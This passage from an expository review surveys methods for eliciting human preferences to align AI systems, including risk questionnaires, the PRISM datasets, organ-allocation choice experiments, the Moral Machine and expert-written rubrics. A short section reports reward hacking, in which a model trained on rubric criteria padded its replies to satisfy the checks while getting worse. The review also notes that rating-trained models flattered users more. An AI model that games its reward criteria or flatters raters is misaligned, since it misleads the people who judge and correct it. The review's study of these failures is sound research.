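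### Broad profiles or fitted models

Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that such precision is worth having. They propose asking the general risk question, sorting users into five classes by their answers, and giving each class an AI agent designed in advance. In their example, the agent plans to reach the airport six hours before an international flight if the user answers 0 or 1, four hours for 2 or 3, three for 4 to 6, two for 7 or 8, and one for 9 or 10. The agent can later adjust to its user's choices, but choices in one area affect only that area, so a preference for tight flight connections wouldn't change how it handles the user's pension.

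The alternative they criticise is to fit a model to people's choices between hypothetical lotteries. These tasks are demanding, and even which people appear more cautious depends on the version used. Hypothetical choices also predict choices with real money poorly. A finely fitted model may then reproduce the noise in the answers, whereas a broad class at least doesn't imply more detail than the data contain.

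Research on reliability supports part of this argument. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. Reliability, defined as the share of the differences between people that is not random error, averaged 0.61 for self-rated willingness, 0.60 for reported conduct and 0.25 for behavioural tasks such as lotteries. If developers have to choose between one direct question and one lottery task, the question looks like the better choice.

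A reliability of 0.61 still leaves many people in the wrong class. If it applies to the German question, random error has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Someone whose true position is 5, in the middle of the largest class, would then be misclassified about 31% of the time, and someone at 2.5, in the middle of a narrower class, about half the time. More questions would help. *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components* reports that the general factor from the 39 measures had a reliability of 0.85 over six months, and at that level the 31% would fall to about 10%. But a long battery of tests would lack the simplicity that made the proposal attractive.

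An accurate class also doesn't settle how an agent should act. Bagaïni and colleagues found low agreement between different measures of risk preference, and questioned whether they capture the same thing. The airport times are only an illustration, and Clatterbuck and colleagues call for research on the scheme. The general question is also about how people see themselves, and most of the risks they think of are their own. A surgeon who skydives may be very careful with patients, so a triage policy would need questions about triage.

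### What people say matters and what they reward

To test whether people's stated priorities match their later judgements, researchers need both from the same people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains both for 1,500 people born in 75 countries. In late 2023, participants wrote a short statement of how an AI should behave and used sliders to rate how important attributes such as factuality, creativity and safety were. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, some on any topic they liked and others on their values or a controversial subject.

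Up to four models answered each opening message. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. After the conversation, they rated the best answer on each attribute and said how much that attribute had mattered in choosing it. How much they said an attribute had mattered was only weakly correlated with how important they had rated it beforehand.

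That could mean that people don't know what they want, or that a word like "factual" means something different in a survey and in a conversation. It could also be hard to tell whether an answer has the attribute. Chen and colleagues examined this last problem with 29,347 of the rated answers. For each of seven attributes, they tested whether people who gave it a higher priority also rewarded it more, and they measured the attribute in three ways:

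- A text proxy is one feature that a computer can calculate from the answer. For factuality, it was the number of figures and capitalised words per 100 words.
- A lens composite combines twelve text features, weighted by how well they predict participants' perceptions of the attribute. The name comes from a theory of judgement in which people infer a hidden quality from visible cues.
- An aggregate profile is the average score that other participants gave the model behind the answer. An answer counted as factual if people generally found that model's answers factual.

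How well people's slider priorities matched their ratings depended heavily on how the attributes were measured, and someone using only text proxies would have concluded that the sliders were useless. When a person's relative priority for an attribute was one standard deviation higher, the rating gain from a one-standard-deviation increase in that attribute rose by 0.00 points with text proxies, 0.33 with lens composites and 0.85 with aggregate profiles.

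Most of the proxies were poor measures of what people perceived. Figures and capitalised words had almost no relation to perceived factuality, but participants tended to see longer answers as more factual. A person who values factuality might therefore reward long answers and ignore the figures. The profiles came closer to what people meant, and the match was specific to each attribute. When Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the profile of a different attribute, the average effect was −0.06, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairs in the same analysis.

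The profiles also average many people's judgements, so they contain less noise than a measure of one answer. Chen and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the difference, and the gap between profiles and lens composites could be due to chance. Even the best match was small. A one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with 5.56 more rating points, and the survey never asked about length.

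Participants who had asked, in their own words, for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. Their relative priorities for the seven attributes added no detectable information about how much weight they gave length. This is a good reason for questionnaire designers to ask about concrete features as well as broad values.

### How much personal information adds

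Chen and colleagues also trained a model on everyone's ratings to predict which of two answers a participant would rate higher in a conversation the model had not seen. It was right for 65.8% of pairs. They tried four ways of adding the importance ratings, and none detectably improved the predictions. The largest gain from any personal information was 0.13 percentage points, which came from written feedback such as requests for shorter answers. A more flexible model of everyone's ratings, without personal information, gained 1.11 points.

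People still differ in what they want. On the study's scale, the average weight on length was 0.23, and people's stable weights varied around it with a standard deviation of 0.17. If those weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people would prefer shorter answers. But half the participants had six conversations or fewer, which is too few to identify those people. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.02.

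Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested personalisation on the people themselves. Two years after the original study, 530 participants returned and talked to four versions of a language model without knowing which was which:

| Version | Average rating compared with the general-purpose model |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's pooled ratings | +4.3 |
| Trained on the same ratings, with settings learned for each person | +5.8 |
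| Given a written profile of the person | −3.6 |

Individual settings improved on pooled training by only about 1.5 points out of 100. The written profiles contained demographic details and, for some participants, a summary of their stated preferences and past conversations. Models given these profiles wrote shorter replies, which explains much of their poor performance.

The profiles were not badly out of date. When participants saw the statement they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Agreeing with an earlier answer is easier than producing the same answer again, so this figure probably overstates how stable their preferences were.

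PRISM-X is evidence against any general rule that self-reports beat fitted models. It doesn't refute Clatterbuck and colleagues, because they criticized models fitted to hypothetical lotteries, while PRISM participants rated real answers to their own questions, a much more natural task. Higher ratings also don't necessarily mean better answers, because the models trained on ratings flattered people more and acted more like a friend, and participants gave higher ratings for both.

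All these results concern chatbot answers rather than high-stakes decisions such as who gets a kidney, and a careless rating in PRISM harmed no one. The 0.13-point figure is therefore weak evidence of what a hospital would gain by asking its doctors about their priorities. If a hospital showed each doctor the same 50 cases, all described by the same few features, it would probably learn far more about how much each doctor weighs each feature than it could from six conversations on freely chosen topics.

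A developer who uses stated priorities must still decide how to measure each one. Waiting time is straightforward because a patient's record gives it in years, but "urgency" might mean a laboratory score, the chance of dying within a year, or a doctor's overall impression. If the chosen measure differs from what people meant, a policy could give urgency exactly the weight they asked for and still treat the wrong patient first. One remedy is to ask people to judge the urgency of actual cases, then check which recorded measure best matches their judgements.

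### Limited self-insight

Even a well-worded question fails if people don't know their own priorities. Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people have limited access to the causes of their judgements and often explain them with plausible theories about what should have mattered. Chen and colleagues note that people in later experiments gave reasons for choices they had not made. Consistent with this, the reasons people gave in PRISM closely followed how well they thought an answer did on an attribute, but had little relation to the text features that the researchers measured. A participant may sincerely choose an answer for being "helpful" without realising that its length or headings made it seem so.

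*How people know their risk preference* (Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues, 2020) offers a partial defence. 3,493 people in Germany answered the general risk question and then explained what they had been thinking of. They mostly recalled voluntary acts with serious consequences, such as changing career, investing money or moving house. Such acts are sensible evidence of risk preference, and only the person who acted may know whether leaving a job was a willing gamble or a last resort.

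Arslan and colleagues also asked people who saw only these explanations to guess the writers' answers. The guesses correlated with the real answers at 0.27, which shows that the answers rest partly on experiences that others interpret in the same way. But this is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the same person supplied both the answer and the explanation, so a reader who guessed correctly could be agreeing with that person's mistaken self-image.

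In their explanations, respondents mentioned career risks 612 times but smoking only 7 times, and they seldom mentioned risks they had avoided. Answers to a general question may therefore not reflect how people feel about slow, cumulative harm, which many medical decisions involve. However, answers to the general question did predict smoking in the German survey, so they can be informative about risks that people don't think to mention.

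### Memory errors

Questions about past behavior rely less on self-insight and more on memory. A travel assistant might ask how early someone reached the airport for each of their last ten flights. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that people forget old events and the options they turned down, and remember surprising or unpleasant events too well. The traveler's answers could therefore reflect one missed flight more than nine uneventful ones.

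People report some kinds of behavior more reliably than others. Bagaïni and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.91 for reports about smoking but 0.18 for reports about ethical conduct. Smokers know that they smoke, but few people keep count of their small dishonest acts. Recording events as they happen reduces memory errors, but it can also change what people do. Computer records avoid both problems, though they may leave out options that someone considered and rejected.

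The choice of events matters too. *Mapping the Ecology of Risk* included a list of risky choices drawn from ordinary people's suggestions. Participants had encountered these choices about 45 times a year, compared with 26 times for the choices that researchers usually ask about. Even if people remember rare events perfectly, their answers may be a poor guide to everyday decisions.

### The wish to look good

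People may also shade their answers to impress others or protect their self-image. Economists have long dismissed stated preferences as "cheap talk" because people lose nothing by answering falsely. The German results reasonably answer this objection for risk, since people's answers predicted what they did when money was at stake. People may also feel less need to impress a computer, but Clatterbuck and colleagues consider it unclear whether that holds for conversations with an AI.

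The reply is weaker for moral questions. People feel little shame in rating their willingness to take risks at 3 out of 10, but few doctors would admit that a patient's wealth or accent affects their decisions. Such underreporting matters less for an allocation policy, which a hospital has to defend in public, than for a system meant to predict what doctors will do.

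## Choices between hypothetical cases

In a choice experiment, people choose between invented patients, and researchers work out from those choices how much weight they give to factors such as waiting time, so people don't have to put a number on it themselves.

### Building the experiment

The designer first chooses the features. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, did this for kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but medically incompatible donors swap donors. They asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to name four patient characteristics that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. People named age 80 times as something to consider, behaviour that affects health 53 times, general health 44 times and dependents 18 times. The team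 kept the top three. The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its count.

The designer then sets the levels, meaning the values each feature can take. Freedman and colleagues used two per feature: aged 30 or 70, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Three features with two levels each make eight possible patients and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people judged all 28 pairs in random order, and half of them saw the two patients in reversed positions. Larger designs can't cover every pair, so each participant has to see a sample. Six features with four levels each, for example, would make more than eight million pairs.

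Designers also decide whether to force a choice. Freedman and colleagues did, so participants who were torn, or who would have preferred to toss a coin, gave the same label as those who were sure. The heart transplant survey in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) offered a third answer, "too close to call". That answer is informative if it means the two scores are close, but people can also use it to avoid a hard question.

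The last step is to fit the weights. Suppose a researcher describes kidney patients by three features and looks at pairs that differ in only one of them:

| Feature | Levels | Share choosing the patient with the higher level | Score gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained | 5 or 15 | 82% | 1.5 | 0.15 per year |
| Dependents | 0 or 2 | 69% | 0.8 | 0.4 per dependent |
| Years waiting | 1 or 6 | 62% | 0.5 | 0.1 per year |

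Each gap comes from the Bradley–Terry formula, for example ln(0.69/0.31) = 0.8. Dividing the gap by the distance between the levels gives the weight. In a real survey most pairs differ in several features, so researchers fit all the weights together.

A hospital can now score patients whom no participant saw. Patient C would gain 12 years, has one dependent and has waited two years. Patient D would gain 14 years, has no dependents and has waited five years.

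$$r_C = 12(0.15) + 1(0.4) + 2(0.1) = 2.4 \qquad r_D = 14(0.15) + 0(0.4) + 5(0.1) = 2.6$$

The model predicts that 55% of people would choose D, so a policy that follows the scores gives D the kidney. But the model assumes that one dependent is worth half as much as two. If participants only cared whether a patient had any dependents, one dependent would be worth the full 0.8, and C would score 2.8 and get the kidney. Both assumptions fit the survey equally well because it included no hypothetical patients with exactly one dependent, which would have made it possible to distinguish between them.

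### From survey scores to an exchange

Freedman and colleagues fitted two models to their 8,092 answers. One gave each of the eight patients a separate score, and the other scored patients by a weighted sum of the three features. Some of the weighted-sum scores in the published table seem to be listed next to the wrong patients, because they fit a weighted sum only in a different order. In that order, the two models rank the patients identically.

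Participants chose the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94% of that patient's comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with a history of cancer in 6%. Each patient was given a score, and the chance of being chosen over another patient is the patient's score divided by the sum of the two scores. The top patient scored 1 and the second-ranked patient scored 0.236, so the top patient should be chosen over the second about 81% of the time. The first score is about four times the second, but this doesn't mean that saving the first patient is four times as important.

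Partly for this reason, the team used the scores only to break ties. Their program first found the largest number of transplants the exchange could arrange. Among the arrangements that reached this number, it picked the one whose recipients had the highest total score. The team had never asked survey respondents whether two patients of one kind should come before three of another, so the responses gave no basis for arranging fewer transplants to favor some patients.

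In 20 simulated runs of five years each, the exchange matched about 62% of patients whether or not it used the scores. But when it used them, it matched the top-ranked kind of patient nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked kind. Almost all of the change was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types, since the others usually found a match anyway. Replacing the fitted scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order made very little difference.

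That last result is reassuring only if the scores are used just to break ties. If the program could give up transplants to raise the total score, one top-ranked patient would come ahead of four second-ranked patients under the fitted scores, whereas two patients would always come ahead of one under the evenly spaced scores. Freedman and colleagues called the work a proof of concept and advised against using their weights in a real exchange.

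A single set of scores also ignores disagreement. In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) used the same answers to estimate the distribution of weights across people. Each time a patient and donor joined the simulated exchange, the program used a set of weights drawn at random from this distribution to value that donor's possible recipients. Unlike a fixed score, this method sometimes follows minority preferences.

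Freedman measured success by the recipients' average position in the sampled rankings of the eight kinds of patient, where 1 is best. This average was typically 3.24 with varying weights, 3.66 with the single set of scores and 4.06 with equal weights, and all three versions matched about 62% of patients. But the version with varying weights was optimized for the same rankings used to test it, so it was almost certain to do best. More interestingly, it matched more patients of unpopular kinds than the single set of scores did. The drawback is that a patient's chances depend partly on a random draw of someone else's values.

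The United States now ranks candidates for donated lungs by a weighted sum of their attributes and is considering the same system for hearts. Zilberstein and colleagues report that stakeholders' pairwise comparisons of the attributes informed the lung weights.

### Self-driving cars and donated food

The largest choice experiment of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website that opened in 2016. Visitors chose which of two groups a self-driving car should spare when it was about to kill one or the other. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories.

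Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was completely random, and the other 12 included two for each of six features: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The software also varied whether the car had to swerve, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This made about 26 million dilemmas possible. For each feature, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more often people spared characters with one value than with the other, averaged over everything else. People spared the young 49 percentage points more often than the old, a split of about 75 to 25.

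In the Moral Machine survey, people most strongly favoured sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Saudi Arabia, and much stronger in one that included most of Latin America. It also conflicts with rules that a German ethics commission proposed in 2017, which prohibit any distinction by age. Awad and colleagues didn't argue that governments should follow the survey, but they warned that a government that gives children no priority will face a backlash when a self-driving car sacrifices children. Other researchers later trained models on the survey data to predict individual and group judgements, as Keswani and colleagues recount.

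In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) applied the method at a working organisation. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food from shops and canteens to groups such as food pantries. Its dispatchers often allocated food for convenience, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas would be fairer but would mean longer drives for the volunteers.

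The study began with 23 staff, volunteers, donors and recipients, of whom 15 completed every individual session. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance, poverty rate and time since the last donation, and a computer fitted a separate model to each person's answers. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, test them on new pairs, and choose either the fitted model or their own rules, whichever represented them better.

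For each donation, every person's model ranked all the possible recipients. The program then combined the rankings by Borda count, which gives a recipient one point each time a model ranks it above another recipient. Suppose one model ranks three food pantries A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A. B gets three points, A two and C one, so the dispatcher sees B at the top of the list. On past donations, the combined algorithm spread food more fairly than the human dispatchers had, without lengthening the drives. Participants said they trusted the result, but they were partly judging the process, in which they had seen their own views turned into a vote.

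### What control gains and what it leaves out

The main argument for invented cases is that researchers can vary one feature at a time. In hospital records, older patients may also be sicker and have waited longer, so a doctor who chose a younger patient may have done so because of a better chance of survival. In an experiment, the two patients can be identical except for age. Researchers can also vary several features at once and still separate their effects, because random assignment makes the features unrelated on average.

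Invented cases also cover events that real records miss. Awad and colleagues point out that a driver who dies in a crash can't report a dilemma, and one who survives may never have noticed it. No crash database would have yielded the 49-point figure. But that figure depends on the mix of dilemmas, and it averages over cases in which the car is equally likely to meet a doctor or a dog, which isn't the mix found on real roads.

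Designers simplify hypothetical cases to control how they differ. In the Moral Machine experiment, the car recognised every character perfectly, and respondents knew who would die under each option. A real car might have to choose between certainly killing one person and taking a 40% chance of killing three. The second option has the higher expected number of deaths, 1.2 against 1, but some people would still prefer it because everyone might live. Answers about certain deaths don't show how many people would make that choice.

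The short descriptions also leave gaps that people fill for themselves. For example, one person may picture "dependents" as small children and another as adults, so the two are judging different patients. Several of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed wanted to know more about the kidney patients and said the extra facts could change their decision.

Participants can't vote for a feature that the designer omitted, or reject the whole set of options. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses school assignment as its case to argue that collecting individual preferences can hold back social and distributive justice, and calls for more expressive forms of democratic participation. Someone who thinks the real injustice is the shortage of good schools can't express that by ranking schools. Lee and colleagues partly met this objection by taking their features from earlier interviews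 with the people involved, though they took the charity's need for an allocation rule as given.

### How people reason about the cases

In a weighted sum, an extra dependent always adds the same amount to a patient's score, regardless of the patient's other features. The interviews about kidney patients suggest that many people don't think this way. Ten of the 20 participants used cut-offs or otherwise transformed the numbers. One ignored a two-year difference in waiting time because it was small. Another gave waiting time more weight when the patients were close on everything else. When a pair was hard, some participants chose by a single feature and others counted points for each patient.

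Many participants said that assigning weights to features best described what they did, but they could only say which features mattered more, not by how much. Four of the 20 changed their minds as they talked. One first said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't matter, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life.

These interviews probably overstate how untidy ordinary judgements are, because two of the three pairs came from an earlier study where people found them difficult and answered them inconsistently. People may also describe their own reasoning wrongly, as the research on self-insight suggests.

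In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model predicts people's choices better if it can adjust each feature before adding up the results. For example, the model can turn the number of dependents into "none" or "some", and the adjustment to one feature can depend on another. They fitted the model separately to each of 55 people in two kidney studies and tested it on choices not used in fitting. It predicted 90% of these choices correctly in both studies, while an ordinary weighted sum predicted 90% correctly in one and 89% in the other.

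In the richer model of one participant's choices, life-years counted only when a patient had no dependents. A weighted sum can't represent that rule, but it still predicted 76% of the participant's choices, compared with 78% for the richer model, because simple weights can give the same answers as a complicated rule on most pairs. A weighted sum is therefore useful to a developer who only wants to predict answers to similar questions. It is much less suitable for a hospital that has to explain its decisions, or that sees many patients like C, for whom a cut-off and a sloping line give different results.

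### Choosing the next question

Long surveys tire people. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) warns that asking people for a full set of comparisons over the many features of organ allocation would burden them unreasonably. Adaptive questioning, also called active learning, shortens the survey by using each answer to choose the next pair of cases.

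Suppose a participant values a dependent at somewhere between zero and ten years of waiting. The computer asks her to choose between a patient with one dependent and a patient with none who has waited five years longer. If she picks the second, a dependent is worth less than five years to her, and the next question uses two and a half. Five answers narrow the range from ten years to about four months. But if the true value is four years and she answers the first question wrongly, the computer searches between five and ten, and its estimate will end up just above five even if she answers every later question correctly. Practical methods reduce this risk by treating answers as evidence that could be wrong.

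In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues used simulated respondents to compare adaptive and random questions about hypothetical patients. Adaptive questions did better when patients had few features and respondents chose roughly by a weighted sum of those features. They lost most or all of their advantage when respondents used very different rules or relied on facts missing from the survey. When patients had ten features and respondents changed their priorities after 20 or 30 questions, adaptive questions did no better than random ones and sometimes did worse, because they were based on earlier answers that no longer applied.

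Random errors on close pairs did little harm to the better of the two adaptive methods, but it lost its advantage when the weights behind the answers shifted from one question to the next. Real people may both make such errors and shift their weights, since they departed from their usual choice 10 to 18% of the time on certain repeated pairs of kidney cases. Including some random pairs is a sensible precaution, and those pairs also provide a fair test of the fitted weights.

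Zilberstein and colleagues ran such a test with 26 people from academic communities. Their adaptive survey averaged about 40 questions, ranging from 17 to 74, and was followed by ten random questions. Each person's fitted weights correctly predicted 76% of their answers to the random questions, or 80% excluding "too close to call". For the 13 people who had explained their choices in writing, language models given the explanations predicted less accurately than the weights did.

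One survey asked participants to choose between two possible futures for the whole heart transplant system, rather than between two patients. In one comparison, one option had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list than the other, but 55 fewer transplants for people from disadvantaged communities. The argument for this format is that a choice between patients mixes goals with guesses about how to reach them. A participant may favour whoever has waited longest because she thinks that will prevent deaths, and a simulation can check whether she is right.

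In simulations on US data from 2019, a policy optimised for the participants' average weights achieved 95% of the best possible score, compared with 66% for the existing policy. A policy that gave each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life-years achieved 92%, so most of the improvement didn't require precise weights. Weighted totals also leave out some moral views. Several of the kidney interviewees wanted to hold patients responsible for past conduct, and someone who thinks a long wait creates a personal claim to the next organ can't express that by choosing between survival rates.

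### Whose choices count

Few of these samples represent the people a policy would affect. Freedman and colleagues used online workers, and visitors to the Moral Machine selected themselves. Lee and colleagues involved the charity's volunteers and partners. They left out the people who eat the food, reasoning that these people had no experience of how deliveries work, and had staff at the recipient organisations speak for them.

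The choice of respondents can change the result. Keswani and colleagues summarise several studies of opinions on organ allocation. Kidney specialists tended to put medical factors first and wanted policymakers to handle the social ones. Patients in the United Kingdom and Australia considered both medical factors and personal ones such as age, and disagreed about how to balance benefit against equal access. Another team asked ethicists, health professionals and members of the public to judge the same allocation policies, and the groups' preferences differed significantly. These studies didn't fit weights to every group's choices between the same pairs of cases, so they can't show how many kidneys would go to different recipients if a hospital surveyed its doctors instead of its patients.

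Doctors know best how long a transplant is likely to last, and patients know what another year on dialysis is like. Freedman and colleagues doubt that medical training helps much in deciding how much a patient's dependents should count, and the public has at least as good a claim to decide that. One reasonable approach is to have doctors estimate the medical facts in each case and a broader group choose between the patients.

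People with a stake in the outcome may also answer strategically. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* cautions that reported preferences may not be participants' true ethical priorities. For example, a transplant centre with many older patients would gain by understating how much age should matter. Online workers don't have this motive, but they have less reason to think hard about their answers.

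## Expert ratings of what an AI system says or proposes

Developers of systems that give advice show professionals the text itself and record their opinions of it. They do this because nobody can list in advance the features of every reply a chatbot might write to a suicidal teenager, whereas a researcher can describe a kidney patient by three features.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a programme in which more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal replies to people in distress, rated the safety of replies from different models, analysed replies or advised on the approach. A model can learn to imitate the ideal replies. An expert who prefers one reply to another, or rates one higher than the other, produces a preference label.

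Experts can also write criteria that a good reply should meet. A second AI model, the grader, can then check thousands of replies against them without more work from the experts. HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, uses this method. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians, according to National Law Review's *HealthBench*. OpenAI built it as a test, but other researchers have trained models on its criteria.

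### From written criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn a list of criteria into a reward between 0 and 1:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the reply meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. The weight is 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones, and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake.

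Suppose a man writes at midnight that he has had chest pain for an hour and asks whether it can wait until morning.

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Asks about breathlessness and arm pain | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Acknowledges that he is frightened | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids naming a definite diagnosis | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
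| Reward | | 1.9/2.9 = 0.66 | 1.9/2.9 = 0.66 |

Reply B could lead to his death, yet it earns the same reward as Reply A. In training, the model writes 16 replies to each message, the grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes those with above-average scores more likely. With these weights, the algorithm would reinforce A and B equally.

A much larger weight on the ambulance would fix this case. Another solution is to let the worst fault decide the rating. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) does this in a safety test called VERA-MH. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole list and asking for one overall rating from 1 to 10. That worked better than the weighted sum, but makes it harder to see why a reply got its score.

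Criteria seem to help. When Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on a grader's overall ratings without criteria, it scored 23.9% on held-out HealthBench conversations. A model trained with physicians' criteria scored 34.8%. But HealthBench also scores replies by physicians' criteria, so the second model's training was closer to the test.

A model can also learn to satisfy the criteria while its replies get worse. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a model before and after training on criteria. The trained model won on 85.8% of prompts when judged by the criteria, but AI judges that didn't use the criteria preferred the original model on 78.4%. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), which gives these figures, attributes the result to criteria that reward a reply for including something. These criteria carried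 90.2% of the weight, so the model wrote longer replies with more claims. A stock line about consulting a doctor can earn safety points in the same way.

*MetaRubric* (2026) reports that graders sometimes gave credit for a criterion even when the reply no longer contained the required information. Developers who train on criteria should therefore also ask experts to compare whole replies.

### How often experts agree

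*Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (Zhang, Eack and Chen, 2025) introduces PsyCoPref, a dataset of about 36,700 pairs of replies to people seeking counselling. Two hired therapists checked a sample. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses physicians' decisions on whether replies met particular criteria. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), psychiatrists rated replies to invented messages about problems such as psychosis and self-harm. Bentley and colleagues had clinicians read conversations between chatbots and AI models playing people at varying risk of suicide.

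| Source | Who judged | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 therapists | The better reply in 200 pairs | 87% |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | 186 physicians | Whether a reply met a criterion, in 29,511 cases | Unanimous in 77.5% of cases |
| OpenAI | Psychiatrists and psychologists | Whether a reply was desirable, with over 1,800 replies reviewed | 71–77% |
| Bentley and colleagues | 6 clinicians, 3 per conversation | Five aspects of safety in 90 conversations | Alpha of 0.77 |
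| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | Eight qualities of 360 replies, from 1 to 5 | ICC of 0.09 to 0.30 |

The percentages are hard to compare because the rate of chance agreement differs between the tasks. Two therapists choosing at random would agree on half the pairs, so 87% is about three quarters of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The HealthBench physicians judged that replies met the criterion 77% of the time. Two physicians ticking boxes at random at that rate would agree 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²). Pairs of physicians actually agreed about 78% of the time, which is little more than a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

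Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance in a similar way, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects differences between the replies. By convention, an ICC under 0.40 is poor.

### Easy cases, shared training and clear criteria

The therapists' 87% agreement in PsyCoPref comes from pairs of replies that were probably easy to judge. GPT-4o had scored every reply from 1 to 5 on seven principles, such as empathy and support for the client's autonomy, and Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs whose average scores differed by at least one point. The agreement is therefore weak evidence about close pairs, where a counsellor would most need a second opinion.

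Raters will also often agree by chance when nearly every answer is wrong. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians agreed on 80% to 89% of answers, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.56 to 0.66. One of the models they marked got 13.6% of its answers right. Two physicians who each marked 13.6% of that model's answers correct at random would have agreed 76% of the time.

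Shared training may explain part of Bentley and colleagues' high figure. All six clinicians worked for the same company, practised with the scoring form beforehand and received feedback after every 30 conversations. *Beyond the Flag* (2026), a study of suicide risk in online posts, gave its psychiatrists no practice round, to avoid pulling them towards the author's own interpretation of the instructions. But those psychiatrists worked in the author's hospital department, so they probably shared some habits already.

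Clear criteria can produce agreement without much expertise. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports substantial agreement among raters who were not mental-health specialists but used criteria developed with clinicians. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two clinicians' disagreements over one safety check all arose from two questions of definition, which one of them later settled in writing. Settling definitions this way is sensible for a labelling project, but two matching labels may then reflect one clinician's decision.

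Experts can still disagree after clarifying how to use a rating scale. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists had a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales, but they still disagreed, most of all on how well a reply made clear the limits of an AI. On this scale, Expert C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A gave a 4. In interviews, Expert C explained that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the reply didn't pretend to be therapy and suggested professional help.

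Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's view. Turning the ratings into comparisons removes the constant gap between them, but C gave most replies the same mark, so C's ratings would yield few preferences. The labels would then mostly reflect the other two psychiatrists, even though no one had decided that C was wrong.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that expert labels may be least reliable where they matter most. Experts disagreed only slightly more over replies that might support suicidal thoughts or hallucinations than over replies about attention deficit disorder. Ratings were on average about 0.60 points from the group's mean for the first two topics and 0.46 for the third. ICC also falls when the replies are of similar quality, because there are fewer real differences to detect. The dispute over an AI's limits is better evidence for Jafari and colleagues'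 conclusion than the low ICCs, although three psychiatrists can't show how common such disputes are. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) describes a similar dispute among clinicians rating chatbots for teenagers. Even after practice sessions, the clinicians disagreed over how to balance asking about risk early with not raising worries the teenager hadn't mentioned.

In HealthBench, by contrast, Borgohain and Mariathas found that consistent differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their decisions, and the choice of criterion for 15.8%. The remaining 82% depended on the particular case, including how each physician reacted to it and any inconsistency in that physician's own answers. Dropping the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points, so removing harsh or lenient raters would do very little to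 reduce disagreement.

### What a rater of text cannot see

A rater sees only a message and a reply, while a psychiatrist treating a patient can watch the patient's face, read the history and ask another question. One of the psychiatrists told Jafari and colleagues that raters have to imagine the recipient, and added, "But I might imagine a different person than you do."

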